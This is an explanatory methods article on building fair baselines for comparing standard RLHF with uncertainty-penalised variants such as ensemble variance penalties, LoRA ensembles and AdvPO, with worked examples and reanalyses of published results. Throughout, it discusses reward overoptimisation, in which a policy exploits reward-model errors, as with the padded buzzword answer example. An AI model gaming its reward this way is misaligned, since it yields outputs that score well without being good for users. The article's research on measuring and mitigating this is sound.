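# Designing a fair baseline when comparing RLHF with uncertainty-penalised variants

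## RLHF and its uncertainty-penalised variants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of what developers call post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

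The weak point of RLHF is the reward model, which learns from a limited set of comparisons and so gets some scores wrong. Training against it pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Uncertainty-penalised variants estimate how unreliable each score is and lower the reward accordingly. Experiments test whether this helps by comparing a penalised version with a plain one, and the result depends heavily on how the experimenter builds the plain version.

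### The three stages

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting SFT model is both the starting point for later training and the reference for measuring drift.

Next comes the reward model (RM). Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and pick the better one. The RM is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

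P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator agreed with the RM's ranking and 1.31 if not. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that, because the loss depends only on gaps, adding a constant to all of an RM's scores on a given prompt leaves it unchanged, which causes trouble when combining several RMs.

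In the last stage the language model, now called the policy and written π, generates responses, receives scores from the RM and shifts its probabilities towards what scored well. The standard objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_SFT) over the policy's own responses. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. If a typical response is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model, the divergence is about 3 nats. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

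Lambert derives the exact optimum of this objective, in which π*(y | x) is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If the SFT model writes two responses equally often and the RM scores one of them 0.3 higher, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring response 1.35 times as often as the other at β = 1, and 20 times as often at β = 0.1. A small β therefore magnifies small differences in score, including mistaken ones.

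Most RLHF optimises the policy with one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. It also trains a value model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward. The per-token reward usually includes the KL term. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss.

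Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that GRPO has since become the mainstream choice, and they show how it can amplify the effect of a wrong reward score. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8.0, while a padded answer full of bold type and buzzwords scores a spurious 20.0. That outlier raises the mean of the group of four to 9.0. After standardisation, the padded answer has an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer has one of −0.15, so the update discourages the good answer. Most of the early evidence on uncertainty penalties comes from PPO, and it seems unwise to assume that the findings apply unchanged to GRPO.

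Best-of-n sampling uses an RM without training the policy. It draws n responses from the SFT model and returns the one that the RM scores highest. Its divergence from the SFT model is usually taken as log n − (n − 1)/n, though Eisenstein and colleagues treat this as an upper bound. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only 8.4 for n = 12,500, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. Best-of-n is useful in comparisons because it tests the reward signal without the instabilities of RL.

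### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score on the RM keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. It is hard to measure directly because true quality means quality as judged by humans, and the measurement needs a great many of their judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" RM and treated its scores as true quality. The gold RM labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy RMs of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy only against a proxy RM and used the gold RM to score its responses during training.

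Gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

RL: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

Here a controls the early gain and b the later loss. (The paper calls these α and β, but its β is not the KL coefficient.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, so halving b doubles the peak's height and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores. RL also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and the researchers warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across the two methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this experiment as its closest empirical predecessor.

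Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy score cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, picking responses with high proxy scores partly picks responses with high noise. Gao and colleagues show that the share of the gain that is real then equals the variance of the gold score divided by the total variance. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, half of every proxy gain is real, so the gold score still rises with the proxy score. For gold reward to fall, either the noise must be badly behaved or the proxy's errors must be concentrated in the responses towards which optimisation moves the policy. An uncertainty estimate has to be good on those responses.

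Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later kept this design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold RM. To make the labels more realistic, they also ran versions with 25% of them flipped, since human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time.

### Mean, worst case and uncertainty-weighted

One way to judge how far to trust an RM's score is to train several RMs and compare their scores, which often differ. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten RMs on the same data with the same settings and used each to score the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. The scores varied widely.

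A set of RMs trained for the same task is an ensemble. Coste and colleagues used five, identical except for the random seed, which fixes the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They compared three rules for turning k scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

- Mean aggregation: m = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Worst-case optimisation (WCO): the lowest of the Rᵢ
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO): m − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − m)²

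UWO subtracts λ times the variance of the ensemble's rewards from their mean. A larger λ penalises disagreement more heavily, and λ = 0 reduces UWO to mean aggregation, which has no penalty.

Suppose five reward models score response A at 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and −0.6, and all five score response B at 1.2. The mean for A is 1.5. The squared deviations are 0.25, 0.49, 0.09, 0.36 and 4.41, so the variance is their average, 1.12. The variance for B is zero, so every rule returns 1.2.

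| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean aggregation | 1.50 | 1.20 | A |
| UWO, λ = 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.20 | A |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.20 | B |
| WCO | −0.60 | 1.20 | B |

The switch from A to B comes at λ = 0.3/1.12, or about 0.27. This threshold depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every score doubles the gap between the means but quadruples the variance, which moves the switch to about 0.13. A value of λ copied from another paper therefore means little unless the rewards have the same scale. The variance formula also matters a bit, since dividing by k − 1 instead of k, as some implementations do, raises the penalty by a quarter when k = 5.

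Whether B is the right choice depends on whether the fifth RM noticed a real flaw in A or simply scored A wrongly, and the formula can't distinguish the two. Coste and colleagues had the reverse case in mind, in which a single faulty RM overrates a response. For example, if response C scores 0.9 from four RMs and 3.9 from the fifth, its mean is also 1.5, so mean aggregation places it above B even though four of the five RMs score it below B. UWO with λ = 0.5 gives C 0.78 and WCO gives it 0.9, so both put B first. A variance penalty treats a single unusually high score the same as a single unusually low one. Overrating by a single RM is probably the more common problem during training, since training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses.

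The free constant in the Bradley–Terry loss can change which response the penalised methods prefer. If we add 5 to the fifth RM's scores for A and B in the earlier example, they become 4.4 and 6.2, but the RM's preference and training loss stay the same. The lowest score for A is now 1.8 and the lowest for B is 1.2, so WCO switches to A. UWO with λ = 0.5 also switches, with 2.04 for A against 0.20 for B. Mean aggregation still favours A by 0.3, as before. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small term to the RM's training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without some such correction, a comparison may put the penalised arms at a disadvantage without affecting the mean-aggregation arm.

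Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, in which an imagined adversary may distort the distribution of rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so. The formula gives the mean if the penalty is prohibitively large, WCO if there is no penalty, and UWO if the distribution is bell-shaped, with a λ that can be tied to β. They also caution that small ensembles give a very rough estimate of the variance, which is the quantity λ multiplies. With five RMs, the relative error of that estimate is about 71%.

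### Where the uncertainty comes from

Full ensembles are simple, but they need k times the memory and computation of one RM. They also miss any error that all the members share. When every RM overrates the same habit, the variance is low and the penalty has almost no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. Policies tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

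A cheaper ensemble shares most of its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a large model's weights frozen and trains a pair of small matrices alongside them, often with less than 1% of the original number of parameters. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built their method, UP-RLHF, on several such adapters over one base model. Adapters trained in the ordinary way turned out too alike to give useful uncertainty estimates. So the researchers stacked one matrix from each adapter into a single large matrix and added a term to the training loss that favours a high nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which serves as a computable stand-in for the matrix's rank. Identical adapters would give the stack no more rank than a single one has. Their objective is

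r(x, y) − β · log(π / π_SFT) − λ · u(x, y)

where r is the ensemble's mean score and u its standard deviation. In practice they subtract from u its running average over all the samples seen so far, and they optimise the KL part separately from the reward. Because u is a standard deviation and UWO uses a variance, the two penalties behave differently. At a standard deviation of 0.1, UWO's variance is just 0.01, and at a standard deviation of 2 it is 4. UWO forgives small disagreements and comes down hard on large ones, so the same λ means different things in the two methods.

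Zhai and colleagues also argue that the KL term alone is not enough. If the policy samples a poor response that has become less probable than it was under the SFT model, the log ratio is negative, so the KL "penalty" increases that response's reward. A term based on the RM's uncertainty avoids this problem, provided that the uncertainty is high for poor responses.

It is possible to do without an ensemble altogether. An RM computes its score by multiplying a vector e, the last-layer embedding of the prompt and response, by a vector of learned weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reason that the embedding comes mostly from broad pretraining and is fairly dependable, whereas the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. They estimate the uncertainty of a score as

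U(x, y) = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b is a constant and M sums up the embeddings of all the responses in the preference data. In a toy case with two dimensions, let the data contain a hundred times as much of the first direction as of the second, so that M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response pointing along the first direction then has uncertainty 0.1b, and one pointing along the second has uncertainty b. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, so the case for the formula rests more on their experiments with known gold rewards, in which U tracked the gap between proxy and gold.

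Their training method, AdvPO, searches a confidence region around the reward model's learned final-layer weights for the one set that makes the policy look worst on average compared with a set of reference responses. It then trains the policy against those weights instead of subtracting U from each reward. Because AdvPO uses the same worst case for all responses, whereas a per-sample penalty can assume a different one for each, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the researchers prove that the result is less pessimistic than with per-sample penalties. The reference responses complicate comparisons because they may be good answers written by people, in which case the AdvPO arm trains on information that a standard PPO arm never receives.

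More recent RMs output a reward distribution instead of a single number. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train an RM to output a mean and a standard deviation, using ordinary preference pairs and averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the two responses' reward distributions. They found that the standard deviation is largely uninformative except relative to the gaps between means, so they measure a response's uncertainty as the average overlap, from 0 to 1, between its reward distribution and those of other recent responses. The policy receives the mean minus λ times this overlap.

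Under this definition, a response with an extreme score gets a smaller penalty than an ordinary one, even if the extreme score is spurious. If most responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, another response like them has an overlap of 1. A response with mean 4 has an overlap of only 0.14 with the same standard deviation, and 0.52 with a standard deviation of 3. Sun and colleagues did find higher uncertainty on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as legal questions and Japanese text, so the problem may not arise often. This penalty is still different in kind from a variance across RMs, and a result for one is little evidence about the other.

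*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final-layer weights as random. Pan and colleagues train an RM to predict quantiles of the reward, calibrate the resulting intervals on held-out data, and use the width of the interval to reduce a response's influence on the GRPO update instead of lowering its reward. Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward unchanged and tighten the KL constraint for responses on which their RMs disagree.

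### What "plain" leaves open

Suppose the gold RM scores response B higher than response A in the earlier example. UWO with λ = 0.5 trains the policy towards B. Plain RLHF with a single RM would train it towards A if it used any of four of the five RMs, and towards B if it used the fifth. Plain RLHF with the mean of all five would train it towards A. If UWO beats a single RM, the improvement could come entirely from using five models instead of one. If it beats the mean, the improvement comes from the penalty, since the mean is UWO with λ = 0.

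The size of the win also depends on how plain RLHF is run. With the mean as its reward, an optimal policy that started out writing A and B equally often would write A 1.35 times as often as B at β = 1, which is a slight mistake, and 20 times as often at β = 0.1, which is a gross one. Training length has a similar effect. On the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, a plain run stopped at its peak is a respectable baseline, but the same run continued for long enough is easy to beat. "Plain RLHF" thus covers policies of very different quality, and a penalised method can beat some of them and lose to others. The claim that penalised beats plain can be checked only if it specifies the RM, the value of β and the stopping point.

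## Stating the claim and choosing the arms

The claim that an uncertainty penalty improves RLHF can mean that lowering the reward where reward models disagree gives a better policy than leaving the reward unchanged. It can also mean that several reward models are better than one, or that a whole pipeline, with its own reward models, KL term and settings, beats RLHF as people usually run it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs a different baseline.

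If the claim is that the penalty helps, the baseline is the same ensemble with mean aggregation. If the claim is that ensembles help, the baseline is a single reward model of the same kind, and the comparison need not involve the penalty. If the claim is that this pipeline beats standard RLHF, the baseline is the best standard RLHF achievable with the same resources, and the two may differ in any number of ways. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023), a guide to running RL experiments, similarly separates comparing algorithms from comparing code bases. Comparing code bases can help a practitioner decide which one to use, but it gives little evidence about which ingredient made the difference.

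Methods that get their uncertainty from a single RM have a simpler baseline, the same RM without the penalty. Hahami and colleagues, for example, argue for an RM that outputs a distribution of rewards, so the natural baseline is the mean of that distribution. Using a separately trained conventional RM would add differences in RM quality to the comparison.

Many papers in this area claim both that plain RLHF overoptimises and that the new method does not. Patterson and colleagues point out that the first claim needs much more evidence than the second. One working setting is enough to show that the new method can avoid the problem, but showing that plain RLHF has it requires ruling out that a different β or an earlier stop would have prevented it. A fair comparison should therefore put more effort into the baseline than into the new method. Experimenters tend to do the opposite, because they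 have usually spent months on their own method and know the baseline much less well.

### A ladder of arms

The training conditions in a comparison are called arms. A full set for testing an ensemble penalty looks like this:

| Arm | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| SFT model, no RL | Whether RL training improved anything |
| One RM, tuned β | What plain RLHF achieves when run well |
| One RM as large as the whole ensemble, tuned β | Extra parameters and computation |
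| Ensemble with mean aggregation, tuned β | Averaging, and any difference in how the RMs were trained |
| Same ensemble, penalties shuffled across responses | Smaller or noisier rewards |
| Same ensemble with the penalty, tuned β and λ | (the method under test) |

The SFT arm needs no further training and gives the other scores a zero point. Patterson and colleagues call such arms calibration baselines. When one of them submitted a paper on an agent that played the card game hearts, a reviewer asked for results against a random player, and these showed that the agent and its competitors were all very strong. Patterson and colleagues also recommend "oracle" baselines, which have information that the method under test lacks. Where a gold RM exists, the obvious oracle is a policy trained directly against it. Suppose plain RLHF reaches a gold reward of 1.0 and the penalised version reaches 1.2.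 The penalty has closed two thirds of the gap between plain RLHF and the oracle if the oracle reaches 1.3, but only a twentieth if it reaches 5.0.

The single-RM arm should cover several RMs, because any one may be unusually good or bad by chance. Coste and colleagues optimised against each of their five RMs separately and averaged the results. Picking the RM with the lowest validation loss would have been a poor substitute, because in their best-of-n runs the RM with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were.

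Experimenters often leave out a single large RM, although it can be a strong competitor. Eisenstein and colleagues trained RMs of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters and measured win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge scored the selected response above one from the SFT model. In best-of-n on TL;DR, responses selected by the mean score of five 220-million-parameter RMs won 72.1% of the time, even when the ensemble was the more diverse of the two kinds they tested. A single 770-million-parameter RM, smaller than those five together, won 79.2%. Five 770-million-parameter RMs won 85.0%, and a single 3-billion-parameter RM won 85.3%. On dialogue, the single larger RM was 0.7 points ahead in the first comparison and 1.3 points behind in the second. So an ensemble that beats one of its own members may still lose to a single RM with no more parameters than the whole ensemble.

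Coste and colleagues reasonably reply that a larger RM needs a larger pretrained model, whereas an ensemble only needs more fine-tuning of an existing one. If no larger model is available, the experimenter can drop the larger-RM arm and restrict the claim accordingly. Omitting the mean-aggregation arm is much harder to justify, since its RMs are already trained and it needs only further policy runs.

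### A placebo for the penalty

A penalty could improve results even if it carried no information about which responses are bad. Subtracting a penalty changes the spread of the rewards, and GRPO divides by that spread before updating the policy. Many PPO implementations do something similar. Suppose the mean scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalties have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to the scores. The combined standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12, so after the division the scores count for about 11% less. The policy then moves more slowly towards responses the RMs score highly, which alone may look like a benefit in a run that would otherwise overoptimise.

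A placebo arm would test for this. The experimenter computes the penalties as usual, then shuffles them among the responses before subtracting them, which keeps their average and spread but breaks the match between penalty and response. If the real penalty beats the shuffled one, it matters which responses are penalised. If the two do equally well, the penalty is slowing optimisation in general, and a higher β or an earlier stop might do the same without an ensemble. This arm is a suggestion modelled on drug trials, and Coste, Eisenstein, Zhai and their colleagues did not run one.

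Ensemble uncertainty may carry little information. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, by Gleave and Irving (2022), tested ensembles of RMs trained on resampled data. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the estimated uncertainty in that study was only weakly related to the RMs' actual errors, and using it to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving partly attribute this to the similarity of RMs fine-tuned from the same language model, which is how most ensembles in this literature are made.

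With GRPO, penalties should be shuffled only within each prompt's group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any part of the penalty that the whole group shares, and shuffling across prompts would turn that part into noise. If the RMs' scores diverge more on long responses, the real penalty is partly a length penalty and could beat a fully shuffled placebo for that reason alone. Shuffling only among responses of similar length would test whether the penalty has any benefit beyond its effect on length.

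The placebo can't replace tuning β for the mean-aggregation arm. Suppose the penalty always equals a quarter of the mean score, so the penalised reward is 0.75 times the mean. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so this is the same as mean aggregation with β raised by a third, say from 0.03 to 0.04. The penalised arm might well beat its placebo, even though mean aggregation with the higher β would do just as well.

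### Splitting the gain

With a single-RM arm, a mean-aggregation arm and a penalised arm, the total gain splits into two parts:

penalised − single RM = (mean ensemble − single RM) + (penalised − mean ensemble)

The first bracket is the gain from averaging and the second is the gain from the penalty. All the scores have to come from the same judge and the same prompts. The brackets can have opposite signs, so it is better to report both than to give the penalty's gain as a percentage of the total.

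The split measures the effect of the penalty only when it is combined with averaging. To measure its effect without averaging, an experimenter could add an arm that takes the score from one RM and the penalty from the disagreement of the whole ensemble. That arm uses the RMs already trained for the other arms.

Eisenstein and colleagues published enough numbers to calculate the split. At each size they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them two kinds of five-member ensemble. The RMs in a fine-tune ensemble all come from the same pretrained model, while those in a pretrain ensemble each come from a different one. The penalised rule subtracted the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. For best-of-n they drew 64 responses per prompt on TL;DR and 32 on dialogue, and they used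 a larger RM to compare the selected responses with the SFT model's. The table gives win rates in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Task, RM size and ensemble | Single RM | Mean | Mean minus std. dev. | Gain from averaging | Gain from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M, pretrain | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| TL;DR, 770M, pretrain | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 | +5.8 | −0.3 |
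| TL;DR, 3B, fine-tune | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| TL;DR, 3B, pretrain | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | +4.7 | −0.5 |
| Dialogue, 3B, fine-tune | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | +2.6 | −1.7 |
| Dialogue, 3B, pretrain | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 | +3.7 | −1.9 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from averaging. With the largest RMs, the penalty adds nothing on TL;DR and seems to do some harm on dialogue. Anyone who compared only the penalised ensemble with the single RM on TL;DR would see a gain of 4.2 points and might credit it to the penalty. The other aggregators don't change this conclusion much. With the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the median won 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%, both below the mean.

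On TL;DR, whether the RMs in an ensemble shared a pretrained model made more difference than the choice of aggregator. RMs that share a pretrained model also share some of its mistakes. The summary that a 3-billion-parameter RM scored highest out of 64 got an average score of 2.88 from that RM, 2.63 from RMs with the same pretrained model, and 2.35 from RMs with other pretrained models. Disagreement within a fine-tune ensemble, whose RMs share a pretrained model, therefore understates the true uncertainty.

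The judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the RMs, which could have inflated every arm's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the largest RMs with a prompted language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Single RMs still did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks, so the gain from averaging looks real.

How the gain splits between averaging and the penalty can change with β. In RL on TL;DR with the smallest RMs and β = 0.01, the policy reached a reward of −1.78 with a single RM, −0.82 with the mean of a pretrain ensemble and −0.96 with the penalty added, so averaging gained 0.97 and the penalty lost 0.14. When each arm uses its own best β, the rewards are −0.40, −0.34 and −0.25, so averaging gains 0.05 and the penalty 0.09. The total gain falls from 0.83 to 0.15, and the penalty now contributes more of it than averaging does. Differences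 as small as 0.05 and 0.09 may be noise, but the fall in the total is large. Most of the apparent advantage at β = 0.01 came from running the single-RM arm at a β that suited it badly.

These experiments were not entirely fair to the penalty either. Eisenstein and colleagues always subtracted one standard deviation, which fixes λ at 1 in a penalty of that form. A smaller weight might have done better on dialogue, where the penalty seems to have been too strong. Their results are good evidence that this penalty at this weight adds little to the mean. Showing that no penalty would help requires a search over λ, just as showing that plain RLHF fails requires a search over β.

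### When the mean is not enough

Coste and colleagues judged penalties more favourably. In best-of-n with 25% of the preference labels flipped, mean aggregation overoptimised, while WCO and UWO did not.

They also compared the final responses, selected from 12,500 candidates, with those that single RMs selected. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over a single RM. With 44-million-parameter RMs, the mean won 57.8% of the time, WCO 58.3% and UWO 58.2%, with standard deviations of about one point. Although the mean overoptimised, its final responses were about as good as the others by this measure. The claim that the penalty prevents overoptimisation is therefore separate from the claim that it gives a better result, because a gold reward that has passed its peak may still be high.

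In best-of-n, the penalty accounted for a larger share of the gain when the reward model was weaker. At 7 million parameters the mean won 57.7% and UWO 61.3%, while at 1.3 billion they won 72.3% and 73.8%. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar tendency on TL;DR, where the penalty helped both kinds of ensemble at 220 million parameters, only the fine-tune ensemble at 770 million (by 0.2 points), and neither at 3 billion. The penalty mattered more in PPO, where the mean won 50.8% and UWO 59.0% at 7 million parameters, so its share of the gain in best-of-n is a poor guide to its share in RL.

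The paper's abstract attributes improvements of up to 70% in best-of-n to conservative optimisation (WCO and UWO). In the results, however, all three ensemble rules, including the mean, gain up to about 75% over the average single RM under label noise. The abstract's figure is a total gain, much of which comes from averaging.

The two groups also applied very different amounts of optimisation. Choosing the best of 64 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, while choosing the best of 12,500 corresponds to 8.4. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used the smaller number, may have stopped before the mean began to fail. Their labels also came from people, whereas Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random and found that RMs trained on flipped labels disagreed much more from the outset, which gives a penalty a stronger signal. Most plausibly, the mean is enough when the RMs are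 good and the optimisation is mild, and a penalty starts to help when the RMs are weak or the policy is optimised hard against them. A comparison that stops early or uses only clean labels will tend to miss that benefit.

### UP-RLHF as a worked case

Zhai and colleagues tested UP-RLHF, their method based on LoRA ensembles, on summarisation and dialogue. For summarisation, on TL;DR, they used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward models (RMs) built on a 350-million-parameter model, and they relabelled the preference data with a 6-billion-parameter gold RM. For dialogue, they used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for both the policy and the RM, kept the human labels, and used a separate 3-billion-parameter model as the gold RM.

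In the headline comparison, UP-RLHF beat "RLHF" in gold reward by a large margin on both tasks, and on TL;DR it did so at a lower KL divergence. The RLHF arm used one RM with all its weights fine-tuned, while the UP-RLHF arm used a diverse LoRA ensemble with five members. The reward models differed in accuracy on held-out comparisons:

| Reward model | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One RM, fully fine-tuned (RLHF arm) | 0.694 | 0.685 |
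| Ordinary LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.710 |
| Diverse LoRA ensemble (UP-RLHF arm) | 0.697 | 0.720 |

RM quality, averaging and the penalty therefore all changed at once. The problem is worst on dialogue, where the UP-RLHF arm started 3.5 percentage points ahead in accuracy. The ordinary LoRA ensemble already accounts for 2.5 of those points. Without a figure for a single LoRA reward model, we can't tell how much of the 2.5 points comes from LoRA and how much from averaging. Using one adapter from the ensemble as the baseline would also be unfair, because the training loss applies to the average of the five scores, so no adapter was trained to rank responses correctly on its own. A fair single-RM arm would need a LoRA adapter trained by itself.

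On TL;DR the accuracies are almost equal, which makes the main result there slightly easier to trust. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained at each size also had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, yet they often disagreed about which of several responses was best.

Zhai and colleagues note that they trained only 1.25% of the parameters for their ensemble on dialogue and 4.53% on TL;DR, while the baseline's RM was fully fine-tuned. The ensemble was still the more accurate reward model, so training fewer parameters doesn't count as a handicap for UP-RLHF. Patterson and colleagues recommend handicapping one's own method when an even match is too expensive, because a win then gives a lower bound on the improvement. That argument doesn't apply here because UP-RLHF had the better reward model.

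The better evidence for the penalty is an ablation on TL;DR, in which Zhai and colleagues ran the diverse ensemble with and without the penalty over four seeds. The policy overoptimised significantly when it trained on the ensemble's mean. With the penalty, the overoptimisation disappeared and the gold reward ended higher, even though the proxy score was lower. This comparison, the second bracket of the split, supports the claim that the penalty helps on TL;DR with small models. Zhai and colleagues didn't run this ablation on dialogue, where it was needed most, so the dialogue result supports only the claim that the whole pipeline beat one version of RLHF.

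The two methods also apply the KL penalty differently. Standard RLHF subtracts β · log(π / π_SFT) from the reward, whereas UP-RLHF uses a separate KL loss, β · (log(π / π_SFT))², and minimises it directly by gradient descent. If ℓ is the log ratio of a sampled response, the derivative of the separate loss with respect to log π is 2βℓ, while the corresponding term in the gradient of the ordinary KL penalty is βℓ. The same β therefore pulls the policy back towards the SFT model about twice as hard in UP-RLHF. The separate loss also bypasses PPO's clipping and value model.

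Zhai and colleagues give no values for β or λ and do not specify where they put the baseline's KL term. If the baseline followed the standard form, the same β would have restrained its policy less than UP-RLHF's, which could by itself explain part of UP-RLHF's lower KL divergence. The ablation may have the same flaw. Zhai and colleagues had earlier tested the ensembles without a penalty by training policies on the standard objective. If they reused those runs in the ablation, the KL term changed along with the penalty. A clean rerun would use the same KL loss in every arm, set λ to zero for the mean-aggregation arm and tune β separately for each arm.

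These criticisms apply to the January 2024 preprint. In November 2024, Zhai (2024) released *UP-RLHF*, a data release containing the implementation and evaluation cases judged by GPT-4, which the preprint does not include. The *Yuanzhao Zhai* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2026 version in *Information Processing & Management*, with "diversified" instead of "diverse" in the title. Anyone who cites the headline result should say which version they mean and check which reward model its RLHF arm used.

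## Choosing and matching the reward models

If the penalised arm uses a better reward model (RM) than the plain arm, its gold reward can peak higher and later even when the penalty has no effect, and people take that same pattern as evidence that a penalty works. Gao and colleagues fitted the RL curve gold reward = d · (a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. In their fits, a stayed the same for every RM size, so a larger RM only lowered b. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to one of 20.

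### What should be equal

All the RMs should use the same training and validation comparisons. Some ensembles vary the training data to make their members more diverse. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so each RM saw about half of the data. This improved the uncertainty estimates slightly, but not significantly. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data, on the grounds that training on less raises the validation loss. If an ensemble does resample, the single RM should still train on everything, since someone running plain RLHF would have no reason to discard half of the labels.

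Experimenters who add label noise should flip the labels once and give every RM the same flipped set. If each of five members gets its own random 25% of flips, the majority of the five labels is correct about 90% of the time, so the ensemble as a whole effectively trains on about 10% noise while the single RM trains on 25%. Coste and colleagues avoided this by training all five members on identical data. Real annotation errors are also shared, since every RM trained on a dataset gets the same wrong labels.

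The base model may matter more than anything added on top of it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, found that model size and initialisation affected performance most. Some of its RMs started from generic Qwen 3 language models and others from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. If the penalised arm starts from a Skywork model and the plain arm from a generic one, the penalised arm benefits from about 26 million extra comparisons. There is good reason to start from a preference-tuned model when an uncertainty method freezes the base model and trains only a small part on top, but the plain arm should then start from the same model.

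The number of epochs, or passes through the data, should also match, and so should the RMs' accuracy on held-out comparisons. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) shows how far apart accuracies can be. It trains an RM with several internal experts, merges these into an ordinary RM, and compares the result with a single RM and with ensembles of four, all built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. On the helpfulness half of Anthropic HH, the ensembles ranked about 55% of the test pairs correctly and the single RM only 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. With 500 test pairs the standard error is about 2.2 points, so bad luck in the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the single RM's low score.

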